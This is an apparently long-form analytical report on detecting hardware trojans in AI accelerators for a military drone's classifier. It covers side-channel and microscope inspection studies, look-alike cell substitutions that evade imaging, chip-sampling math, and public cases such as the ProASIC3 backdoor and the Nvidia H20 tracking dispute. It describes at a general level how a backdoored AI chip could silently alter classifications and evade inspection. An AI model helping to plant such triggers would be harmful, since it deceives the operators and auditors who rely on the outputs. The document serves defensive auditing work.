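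Measurements of power and timing can sometimes reveal a trojan before it is triggered, because even an idle circuit draws a little current and slightly slows the wires it taps. *Early Detection of Hardware Trojans Using Neural Controlled Differential Equations* (2026) describes a dormant trojan's effect on power use as subtle and an active trojan's effect as pronounced.

Chips without hidden circuits also differ from one another, because no factory makes every transistor exactly alike. This makes a hidden circuit hard to detect. Suppose power use varies by 2% among accelerators without hidden circuits. Most of the HAMLOCK circuits would add 0.05% or less, which is at most one fortieth of that variation. Measuring the same chip a thousand times averages out instrument noise but not the differences between chips.

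The inspector also has to know how much power a chip without hidden circuits uses. If the foundry is under suspicion, its chips can't serve as golden references. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* proposes training software on the power traces of benign devices and flagging any chip that deviates from them. The method needs no examples of attacks and would suit a ministry that wants to screen all 500 drones. But someone still has to establish that the training devices were benign.

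*Reference-Free EM Validation Flow for Detecting Triggered Hardware Trojans* (Tahghigh and Salmani, 2026) describes a method that compares a chip's measurements with one another instead of with those of a trojan-free "golden" chip. The researchers held a probe over an FPGA to record its electromagnetic emissions while it encrypted data. When a trojan switched on partway through a series of 1,000 inputs, the recordings fell into two clearly separate groups.

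A trojan that stays dormant throughout the test would not produce that second group. The method also flags a chip as suspicious only if at least 20% of its recordings look abnormal, but Tahghigh and Salmani say a triggered trojan may appear in only 2–5% of them. If the trigger is a pattern on a truck's roof that no tester has seen, the trojan will probably not appear in any recordings.

### Comparing a chip with its design file

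Photographing the circuits avoids the problem of triggers, because a dormant circuit takes up as much space as an active one. *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2023) tested how well this works on four real chips, made with 90-, 65-, 40- and 28-nanometre processes.

The layout of such a chip consists mostly of standard cells, small ready-made blocks that each perform a simple logical operation, with filler cells in the gaps. The researchers could not alter the chips after manufacture, so a red team altered the layout files instead. In each file, it replaced four logic cells with filler and changed six others to different cells. To the inspectors, the chip therefore appeared to have four added cells and six replaced ones.

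The inspectors, or blue team, did not know where the changes were. They milled and etched away the silicon from the back of each chip, then photographed the lowest layer with a scanning electron microscope. Their software lined up thousands of pictures with the layout and checked every cell. To find added cells, it looked for vias, vertical connections that appear as bright dots, where the layout showed filler. To find replaced cells, it compared each cell with another with the same label.

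| Process | Cells checked | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | False alarms | Imaging time | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 34 hours | 2 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 | 23 hours | 3 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 | 53 hours | 5 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 | 36 hours | 4 hours |

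The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes among 3.4 million cells, but 40 changes are too few to establish a reliable detection rate. The team found all 18 replaced cells on the three larger processes, but the long-run miss rate there could still be as high as about 15%. At 28 nanometres, it missed three of six, so the miss rate could be anywhere between about 12% and 88%.

Dust and debris caused 161 of the 517 false alarms. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting Manipulations in Microchips* (2023) notes that a speck of dust or a hair can cover a whole row of cells on the 28-nanometre chip. It suggests working in a clean room with a microscope built for photographing chips. Steffen Becker, one of the researchers, told COMPAMED that a better microscope would be a "multi-million dollar investment", but people could quickly sort out a few dozen false alarms by hand.

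The blue team also photographed only small areas, between about 1 and 2 square millimetres per chip. At the rate for the 28-nanometre chip, imaging an accelerator of 100 square millimetres with one microscope would take about five months and produce some 37,000 false alarms. The time depends heavily on the settings. For a 130-nanometre chip of 2.25 square millimetres, the University of Florida's *Lecture 11 Trojan Scanner* (2021) lists imaging times from a few minutes to almost 31 days. The faster settings record less detail.

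### Cells that look alike but do different things

The 2023 red team made its changes at random positions, whereas a knowledgeable attacker would choose a replacement that looks like the original. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* used the same photographs to find out when this is possible. For each type of cell, the researchers aligned 50 examples and kept the vias that appeared in most of them. They then scored the similarity of every pair of cells with the same width but different functions, where a score of 1 means that every via matches.

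| Process | Average similarity | Pairs with a score of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 0.35 | One: XOR and XNOR |
| 65 nm | 0.37 | None, but two XOR and XNOR pairs scored 0.97 |
| 40 nm | 0.37 | One: tie-high and tie-low |
| 28 nm | 0.50 | Five: four of inverter and buffer, one of XOR and XNOR |

The two cells in each of these pairs give opposite outputs. An XOR cell outputs 1 when its two inputs differ, and an XNOR cell outputs 1 when they match. A buffer passes a signal on unchanged, while an inverter flips it. Tie-high and tie-low cells supply a constant 1 and a constant 0.

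These pairs look alike in electron microscope images taken from the back of the chip, and sharper images of the same vias would not distinguish pairs with identical via patterns. Exposing the lowest metal layer from the front might distinguish some of the other similar pairs, but probably not the 90-nanometre XOR and XNOR cells.

Imaging may do better if it is sensitive to dopants, the traces of other elements that determine how a transistor conducts. In *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* (2014), Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues made differences in dopants visible both with an electron microscope and with an ion beam, on a chip they had built for the purpose. *Invisible Inversions* predicts that this would be costly and difficult across a whole chip.

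To show what an attacker could do with look-alike cells, the researchers changed the layout of Ibex, an open-source processor. Three swaps in a 65-nanometre version, or two in a 28-nanometre version, gave every program full privileges, though neither version was manufactured. The change is always active, so anyone who tried a forbidden operation would notice it. The researchers say that a version with a rare trigger would need significantly more replacements. HAMLOCK's circuit has to recognise a particular internal state, so it would probably need added cells as well, and the 2023 blue team found all 16 of the added cells in its study.

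Designers can avoid the look-alike cells with little effect on the chip. For the 28-nanometre processor, the researchers told the design software not to use any of the nine cell types in the five matching pairs. The chip's area grew by 0.013%, and timing and power changed by less than 0.05%. An attacker could still insert one of the forbidden cells, but it would no longer resemble the cell it replaced. The researchers also want manufacturers to ensure that no two cell types in a library share a via pattern. Both remedies must be applied before manufacture, so the ministry can request them for a new chip but not for one it has already bought.

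The paper's method also found all 24 replaced cells, including the three that the 2023 study had missed. It raised fewer false alarms than the earlier method at 90 and 28 nanometres, but more than 5,000 at 65 nanometres, where bright spots in the photographs resembled vias. An inspector should therefore use both methods.

The researchers predict that look-alike cells will become more common as processes shrink. This is plausible, but they studied only one cell library at each size, and the rise appears only at 28 nanometres. Another company's 28-nanometre library might contain fewer look-alike pairs.

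### Chips as advanced as current AI accelerators

Recent AI accelerators mostly use processes below 10 nanometres, and there is much less public evidence on whether chips made this way can be inspected. Karadağ, Klix and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 187 papers on recovering circuits from hardware. Only four covered imaging chips at 22 nanometres or below, and none covered the newest type of transistor, introduced around 2022. The review concludes that current processes "cannot be properly verified".

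This conclusion applies to published research. Government laboratories may have better methods that they keep secret, since the equipment is expensive and its main users work in national security and supply-chain assurance. The published work is also hard to check. Karadağ and colleagues could reproduce the key results with only seven of the 30 sets of tools or data that researchers had released.

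Designers might instead try to leave a malicious foundry no room for extra circuits. Knechtel and colleagues tested this idea in a contest using 7-nanometre layouts of six cryptographic circuits. Four teams, of 23 designers in total, spent an estimated 3,240 hours hardening the layouts, mainly by packing the cells and wires more tightly. Three attackers prepared 36 trojans and spent about 1,080 hours trying to insert them.

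Tight packing made the attackers' work harder. Most attempts failed outright or broke rules that a layout must satisfy before a factory can make it. But with their most aggressive method, the attackers inserted every trojan into every layout intended for it, and a few of the results passed the timing checks, the manufacturing checks or both. The winning team had eliminated every group of 20 or more adjacent free sites from one layout, and the attackers still inserted a data-leaking circuit without breaking any manufacturing rule. The results show that a crowded layout is not a reason to skip inspection, although nobody made these chips to test whether they would have worked.

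Researchers can inspect advanced chips with X-rays instead of peeling them apart. Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record* describes a three-dimensional image of part of a commercial chip at a resolution of 4 nanometres. The researchers moved the sample through the beam in tiny steps, and a computer combined the resulting patterns into one picture. This required a synchrotron, a particle accelerator that produces very intense X-rays. They also had to cut out a sample less than 5 micrometres wide, which destroyed the chip.

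*Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* (Fattaruso) reports that collecting the data took 40 hours, which could in theory fall to one hour. If each sample covers about 20 square micrometres of the chip, one square millimetre contains some 50,000 samples. Imaging them all would take more than 200 years at 40 hours each, and almost six years at one hour each.

An earlier technique from the same institute can image a flat chip without cutting out a sample, and has imaged a 16-nanometre chip at a resolution of 18.9 nanometres. Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues (2025) say in *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography* that high-resolution X-ray methods are still too slow for large-scale inspection, and propose ways to collect the data faster. For now, X-rays are more useful for examining a suspicious spot than for searching a whole accelerator.

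### How many chips to destroy

Because electron-microscope imaging destroys the chip, the ministry can inspect only a sample. If someone has altered a share q of a large batch, and the inspector recognises every altered chip, the chance of finding at least one in a random sample of n chips is

1 − (1 − q)^n

If 1% of chips are altered (q = 1%), destroying 20 chips gives an 18% chance of finding an altered one. A 95% chance requires destroying about 300. A small batch needs a somewhat smaller sample, but that sample is still a large share of the stock. If five of the ministry's 500 accelerators contain a trojan, the ministry would have to destroy 225 for a 95% chance of finding one.

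These figures assume perfect inspection. If the inspector recognises an altered chip only half the time, the sample from a large batch has to grow from 300 to about 600. If the attacker used cells that look the same under the microscope, inspection would miss the trojan even if every chip were destroyed to examine it.

The number of chips an inspector needs to examine depends on how the attacker altered them. A foundry prints circuits through masks, which work like stencils, so a change to a mask appears in every chip made with it, and the inspector needs only one chip. If a distributor instead substitutes a few altered chips during shipping, the inspector faces the much harder case of the 1% batch, although the identity check described earlier may catch the substitutes.

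An attacker might also alter only the chips meant for one customer. Suppose a factory makes 100,000 accelerators and puts a trojan only in the 500 for the ministry. A sample of the chips on general sale, however large, would contain no altered ones. The ministry should choose the sample at random from its own deliveries, after the supplier has handed them over. It could also buy some accelerators through an ordinary shop without revealing who they are for, then compare the two groups.

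The ministry can first measure the power use and timing of each chip it plans to destroy. If the photographs reveal no trojan, those measurements can serve as the golden reference for the remaining chips. This replaces an assumption about the foundry with evidence, though natural variation between chips remains.

### When the trojan is in the design file

Puschner and colleagues assumed that the layout file contained no trojan, and *Invisible Inversions* makes the same assumption. If the chip company or the supplier of a licensed block had put a trojan in that file, even a flawless microscope would show no discrepancy between the file and the chip.

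The drone's audit team doesn't even have the accelerator's layout. It could photograph two chips and compare them, as the University of Florida lecture describes for a golden chip and a suspect one. This can reveal a change in one batch but not a circuit present in every chip.

If the chip company shares its design, the team can search it for circuits that have almost no effect in normal use. A trigger fits this description because it is almost always idle. *A Red Team/Blue Team Assessment of Functional Analysis Methods*, by Waksman, Rajendran and colleagues, evaluates FANCI, a tool that does this kind of search. Some legitimate circuits, such as those that handle rare errors, are also idle most of the time, so an expert has to examine what the tool finds.

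An open design, which the company publishes for everyone, lets more people do this search. It does not guarantee that anyone has searched carefully, or that the foundry followed the published file. Open designs may help more with inspection. Karadağ and colleagues say researchers rarely publish photographs of real chips because of legal and intellectual-property restrictions. They propose photographing chips that have both an open design and an openly documented manufacturing process, then publishing the images with the correct answers so that other researchers could test and improve their inspection software.

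Formal verification can be more thorough than reading a design or testing it. An engineer specifies what the circuit should do, and a computer checks a proof that the circuit does this in every state it can reach. Suppose a multiplier for 8-bit numbers contains a hidden counter and returns a wrong product only after a trillion calculations. A tester could try all 65,536 pairs of inputs and find nothing wrong, but an attempt to prove the multiplier correct would fail because of the counter.

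The proof covers only the properties in the specification. If the specification requires only correct multiplication, the proof doesn't rule out a circuit that leaks data through small changes in power use. To rule out HAMLOCK, the proof would also have to cover the stage that produces the final scores, because another circuit could change the scores even if the multiplier is correct. Because the proof applies only to the design, the team would still have to use software from an independent supplier to check that the layout implements the proven design, and then check that the chip matches the layout.

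Photographs probably can't complete that last step for the drone's accelerator today. The small, slow checker that recomputes the accelerator's results is a much better candidate. The ministry could commission an open design with a proof of its arithmetic, exclude look-alike cells, and have the checker made with a 90-nanometre process, for which the 2023 blue team found every change. If the checker were about the size of that team's test area, one microscope could photograph 20 copies in about four weeks. The photographs would very probably reveal cells that the foundry had added through a mask, but could easily miss a handful of substituted chips.

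## Whether suppliers hide capabilities in hardware

Nobody can routinely inspect the inside of an advanced accelerator, so the ministry has to judge how likely tampering is before deciding how much to spend on precautions. People who favour testing usually think a hidden circuit is unlikely, while supporters of provenance think it is likely enough to justify controlling the supply chain. Both sides rely on the same few public cases, some of which have much stronger evidence than others.

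### An undocumented function in a military-grade chip

The best physical evidence comes from the ProASIC3, an FPGA that anyone could buy. It came from the American company Actel, which Microsemi had bought by the time Skorobogatov and Woods (2012) reported a backdoor in the chip in *Breakthrough Silicon Scanning Discovers Backdoor in Military Chip*. The backdoor was in the JTAG port, a standard connection that factories and engineers use to test chips. The port also accepted commands that were not in the manual, and a secret key unlocked some of them.

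Skorobogatov and Woods recovered the key with a technique they had patented, which infers secrets from small variations in a chip's power use. Someone with the key and a connection to the port could disable or reprogram the chip. The function was built into the silicon, so no firmware update could remove it.

The backdoor was built into the chip's test port, so it probably came from the chip's designers, who worked for an American company. The first announcement went further than the evidence. Schneier (2012), in *Backdoor Found (Maybe) in Chinese-Made Military Silicon Chips*, quotes the researchers' statement that the manufacturer had inserted the backdoor and that the chip was made in China. Skorobogatov, in *Latest news on my Hardware Security Research*, recalls that a draft of the paper, made public by accident on 28 May 2012, set off rumours about Chinese manufacturers planting backdoors.

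Microsemi replied on 31 May that it had not designed any feature to bypass customers' security. It said the researchers were describing an internal facility for factory testing and failure analysis, which was disabled in every chip it shipped and which nobody could enter on a customer's programmed chip without the customer's passcode. The researchers published a response, and the two sides never agreed on what to call the function.

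An engineer who wants to know why a chip failed needs to read and change things deep inside it, and so does an attacker. The same circuit could therefore be accurately described as a debugging tool or a backdoor, and its layout would look the same in either case. There is good evidence that the undocumented commands existed, but no public evidence that anyone used them against a customer or that the designers meant them for sabotage.

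The drone's audit team should worry more about who could use an undisclosed capability than about why it was added. If the accelerator had a similar port, a mechanic at an outside depot who knew the key could use it, even if the designers had added it for honest reasons. The team should ask the chip company for a list of all its test modes and a way to disable them permanently. It should record any mode missing from that list as an undisclosed capability, without calling it an attack.

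### The Supermicro report

In October 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese spies had added tiny chips to server motherboards made for Supermicro, an American company. The chips allegedly gave the spies access to the servers. Bloomberg cited 17 unnamed sources and said the operation had reached almost 30 American companies, including Amazon and Apple.

Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied Bloomberg's report. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt the denials. In December 2018 Supermicro said an outside firm had tested samples of its motherboards and found no malicious hardware. Bloomberg did not retract the story and published a longer version of its allegations in 2021.

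Nobody has produced one of the chips for public examination. This counts heavily against the report, because an added component on a circuit board is much easier to find than a few extra cells inside a chip. Anyone with an affected server could have photographed and X-rayed the board and compared it with a clean one. Secrecy might explain why a government agency would withhold its specimen, but it less convincingly explains why dozens of companies would do so for eight years.

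In November 2026, *מה אנבידיה לא מספרת?* (קאהאן, 2026), an article about the alleged smuggling of AI chips in Supermicro servers, mentioned the allegation again, but repeating it adds no evidence for it.

There is much better evidence that American spies have tampered with hardware in transit. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked from 2013 onwards describe National Security Agency staff intercepting servers and routers on their way to surveillance targets, installing hidden firmware and sending them on. The sort of operation Bloomberg described is therefore realistic, even though its story remains unsubstantiated. The manufacturers of the intercepted equipment were not necessarily involved, so an honest supplier would not have protected the buyer.

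### Radios in power inverters

Reuters reported in May 2025 that American experts had found undocumented communication devices in some Chinese-made power inverters, which convert the current from solar panels into the kind the grid uses. They had also found undocumented cellular radios in batteries from several Chinese suppliers. Inverters often have a documented internet connection for maintenance, and utilities put firewalls around it. An undocumented radio could bypass the firewalls and might let someone switch the equipment off from abroad.

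The experts reportedly found the devices by taking the equipment apart, but the only public account is a Reuters report based on two unnamed people. Reuters did not identify the manufacturers and could not determine how many units the experts had examined. China's embassy in Washington said the allegation distorted and smeared the country's achievements. The US Department of Energy said that undisclosed functions might not be malicious, but that buyers needed to know everything a product could do.

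The department's response is sensible. A manufacturer might fit the same radio to every model for remote repairs and forget to list it for some customers, so an undocumented radio doesn't show that anybody planned to sabotage the grid. Without a published teardown of a named model, outsiders can't tell whether an oversight or sabotage is more likely, or how many inverters are affected.

A radio in the drone's camera would be worth finding even if its maker had meant no harm. An enemy could use it to send a digital trigger to a backdoor elsewhere in the drone, though the radio couldn't change a label by itself. Opening a few cameras to look for antennas and radio chips also costs far less than photographing an accelerator's transistors.

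### China's accusation against Nvidia

The argument over Nvidia's H20 began with an American proposal. In May 2025, Reuters reported that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist, wanted rules to track AI chips after their sale and prevent unlicensed ones from starting up. Foster said much of the tracking technology was already built into Nvidia's chips, and independent experts agreed. On 15 May, eight lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act. According to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025), it would have required chipmakers to include location-verification technology in chips before exporting them.

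On 31 July, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over "serious security issues" with the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China to comply with American export limits. Fortune (2025) reported that the regulator cited unnamed American experts, who had supposedly said that Nvidia had mature technology to track, locate and remotely disable its chips. The regulator also mentioned the lawmakers' call for tracking. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) quotes a news report of the same accusation. The regulator does not appear to have published a test, a circuit or a command that would let anyone check the accusation.

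Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. In August it added that the chips had no kill switches and should not have any.

American officials kept discussing new controls. Bloomberg Government's *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (2025) quoted a senior official on possible "software or physical changes" to help locate chips. In the same month, Tom's Hardware covered a report that American authorities had hidden tracking devices in the packaging of some server shipments. Trackers in packaging are not evidence of hidden capabilities in the chips, but a Chinese buyer who found one would probably trust the hardware less.

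In December 2025 it emerged that Nvidia had developed its own location software, which it called Fleet Intelligence. The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips* describes it as software that customers could choose to install and that relied on the chips' security features rather than GPS.

### What Nvidia reportedly told Foster

Foster told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that Nvidia's representatives had privately said the company could implement the act's location requirements (Bot Mutiny, *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking*, 2026). He said they "never put anything in writing", but their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's requests for comment. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had called the mandates "new, untested, and potentially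 infeasible".

This account supports the claim that Nvidia could build a tracking system, but it is not an admission that the chips already contained a secret tracker. The two are easy to confuse because the headline summary of קאהאן's article says the company can track its chips, while the text below it says the company could install a system to do so.

The private remark may not have been new. MIT Technology Review thought it went further than anything Nvidia had said in public, but the Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for location checks, quotes the company as calling software-based verification "technically feasible to develop". The center also says that prototypes already work on Nvidia's H100 chips.

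On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips would have to use its Fleet Intelligence tool to verify the chips' identity and location for government audits. The tool already covered more than 100,000 data-centre chips. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the overhaul as a departure from the company's earlier opposition to tighter controls.

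Three days later, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee that he believed computers containing its chips were being smuggled into China (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026). The same day, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, endorsed adding a set of chip bills to the annual defence act (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). The negotiated text released on 8 December included the Chip Security Act (Techkoll, *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina*, 2026), but both chambers still had to vote on the text.

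### What a location check involves

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version of the Act that a House committee passed in March 2026. That version allows software, firmware, hardware or physical measures, so it does not necessarily require a tracker in the chip. Periodic inspections of the buyer's premises would satisfy it. Rehman objects that an owner who knows when the inspectors are coming can move the evidence first.

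The hardest option to evade is a ping, according to Bot Mutiny's account of the MIT Technology Review article. A trusted server runs the same signed identity check that the audit team would use on a new chip, and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so for a round trip of t milliseconds

maximum distance = 200 × t/2 kilometres

A chip that responds to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 kilometres away, so it can't be in Beijing. A slower response proves little, because network congestion can delay the response from a chip that is where it should be.

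The method fails if someone copies the key. A smuggler could leave a small computer near the server to sign the replies while the real chip runs in another country. The attacks on Nvidia's attestation in 2025 make this a realistic risk. A ping doesn't let the server stop the chip or change its calculations. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* makes a similar point, and argues that Nvidia treats tracking and backdoors as a single problem because it could lose foreign customers' trust over either.

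### Why evidence of tracking isn't evidence of sabotage

China's regulator mentioned tracking and remote disabling in the same sentence, and people who worry about military AI may add a third capability, secretly changing the chip's output. Each capability requires the hardware to do something different.

| Capability | What the hardware must do | What would be direct evidence | What the drone's operator would notice |
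|---|---|---|---|
| Location check | Answer a timed message or report its position | Network traffic or a documented protocol | Possibly nothing |
| Remote disabling | Obey a stop command, or refuse to run without a valid licence | A chip that stops after the command or when the licence expires | No labels |
| Altered computation | Change a number when a trigger occurs | A result that independent hardware can't reproduce | A wrong label that looks normal |

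There is strong evidence that some Nvidia products have the first capability, because Nvidia sells it. Nobody has publicly demonstrated the second in the H20. The regulator's reported accusation did not include the third, so the H20 dispute is not evidence that chips misclassify vehicles on command.

A company that signs a chip's firmware may be able to add any of these capabilities later, within the limits of the circuits. The Center for AI Safety says that a software update could add location checks without new hardware. An audit of today's chip therefore can't rule them out for next year. The drone's audit file should name everyone who can sign an update, as well as the functions present on the day of the audit.

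American lawmakers have so far been more cautious about disabling chips than about tracking them. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* says that a draft of the Chip Security Act avoided mandatory kill switches and prohibited features that could disable a chip without due process. But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Foster plans a bill requiring a licence to operate an advanced chip, which the system would verify before the chip could connect. Even if the law didn't call this a kill switch, it would let a licensor abroad disable a chip by refusing permission.

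### A safeguard for one government and a risk for another

An American export official may see a chip's location check as protection against smuggling, while a defence ministry that bought the chip would see a device that reports the location of its equipment to a foreign company. They may agree about how the check works and disagree only about who should benefit from it.

Disclosure solves part of this problem. If the chip company publishes the protocol, the ministry can decide whether to accept it, and the auditor can test whether the chip sends anything else. But if a court order or secret agreement requires the company to conceal the function, the auditor has much less reason to trust its assurances. Nvidia's denial in 2025 may well have been true, but a foreign auditor could not have verified either the denial or China's accusation from the statements alone.

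According to the CSIS description, the draft excluded edge devices (small computers that work away from data centres), so the act might not cover the drone's accelerator. It could still affect the servers that train the model or recompute its labels. The ministry should find out whether those servers need to contact the supplier, and what happens if they can't. A location check that only reports a missed reply would be an inconvenience, but a licence check that stops the chip could leave the ministry unable to verify any labels if, for example, a cable broke during a war.

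### What the absence of known cases shows

As of December 2026, there is no publicly confirmed case of anyone using a hardware trojan against an AI classifier. The attacks in *Evil from Within* and HAMLOCK were laboratory demonstrations. The lack of confirmed cases is reassuring only to the extent that a real attack would be likely to become public.

Suppose attackers have deployed such trojans in k separate operations, and each has an independent chance c of becoming public. The chance that none becomes public is

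(1 − c)^k

If c is 50%, ten operations would almost certainly have produced at least one known case. If c is 1%, there is a 90% chance that all ten would remain secret, but only about a 5% chance that all of 300 would. The absence of known cases is therefore better evidence against widespread use than against a few careful attacks on military targets.

Suppose someone initially sees a 20% chance that ten such operations exist and an 80% chance that none does. After learning that there are no public cases, they should lower the 20% to about 18% if c, the chance that any one operation becomes public, is 1%, but to about one in 4,000 if c is 50%. People who disagree about whether the lack of public cases is reassuring mostly disagree about c.

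For a drone's accelerator, c is probably low. Few buyers recompute their labels, and hardly anybody destroys chips to photograph them. If the classifier misses a truck, that looks like an ordinary mistake, and an armed force that discovered a trojan might keep it secret. The chance is higher for a popular chip that thousands of researchers study, especially if the trojan affects every copy.

Other hidden capabilities have stayed secret for a long time. From 1970, the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to governments around the world. They weakened the encryption in many of the machines so they could read customers' messages. Suspicions surfaced several times, but journalists didn't publish the full story until 2020. Crypto AG is a closer precedent for the drone than the H20 is, because it deceived military customers about what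 its machines computed.

In September 2024, thousands of pagers that Hezbollah had bought exploded because Israel had hidden explosives in them. Reuters reported that Hezbollah had earlier put the pagers through airport scanners and found nothing suspicious. The attack shows that a state will go to great trouble to sell sabotaged equipment to an enemy, although the sabotage didn't involve a malicious chip.

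Supporters of testing can reply that none of these operations needed a trojan in an accelerator. The attackers used weak ciphers, altered firmware and explosives, which may have been easier. This supports looking for easier attacks first, at least until buyers become good at finding them.

The decisive fact at Crypto AG was who owned the supplier, which supports checking provenance. But the owners had concealed themselves, and an ordinary supplier record would have described a respectable firm in a neutral country. Checking provenance would have helped only if an investigator had looked beyond such records and found the real owners.

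Recomputation would also have missed the weakened ciphers if the second machine had used the same weakened method. It works against a chip that departs from an approved model, whether such chips are common or rare. Its supporters can therefore judge whether the possible harm justifies the effort of rechecking without settling how often suppliers cheat. Rechecking a sample of the drone's frames takes little effort, so even a small chance of a trojan may justify it.
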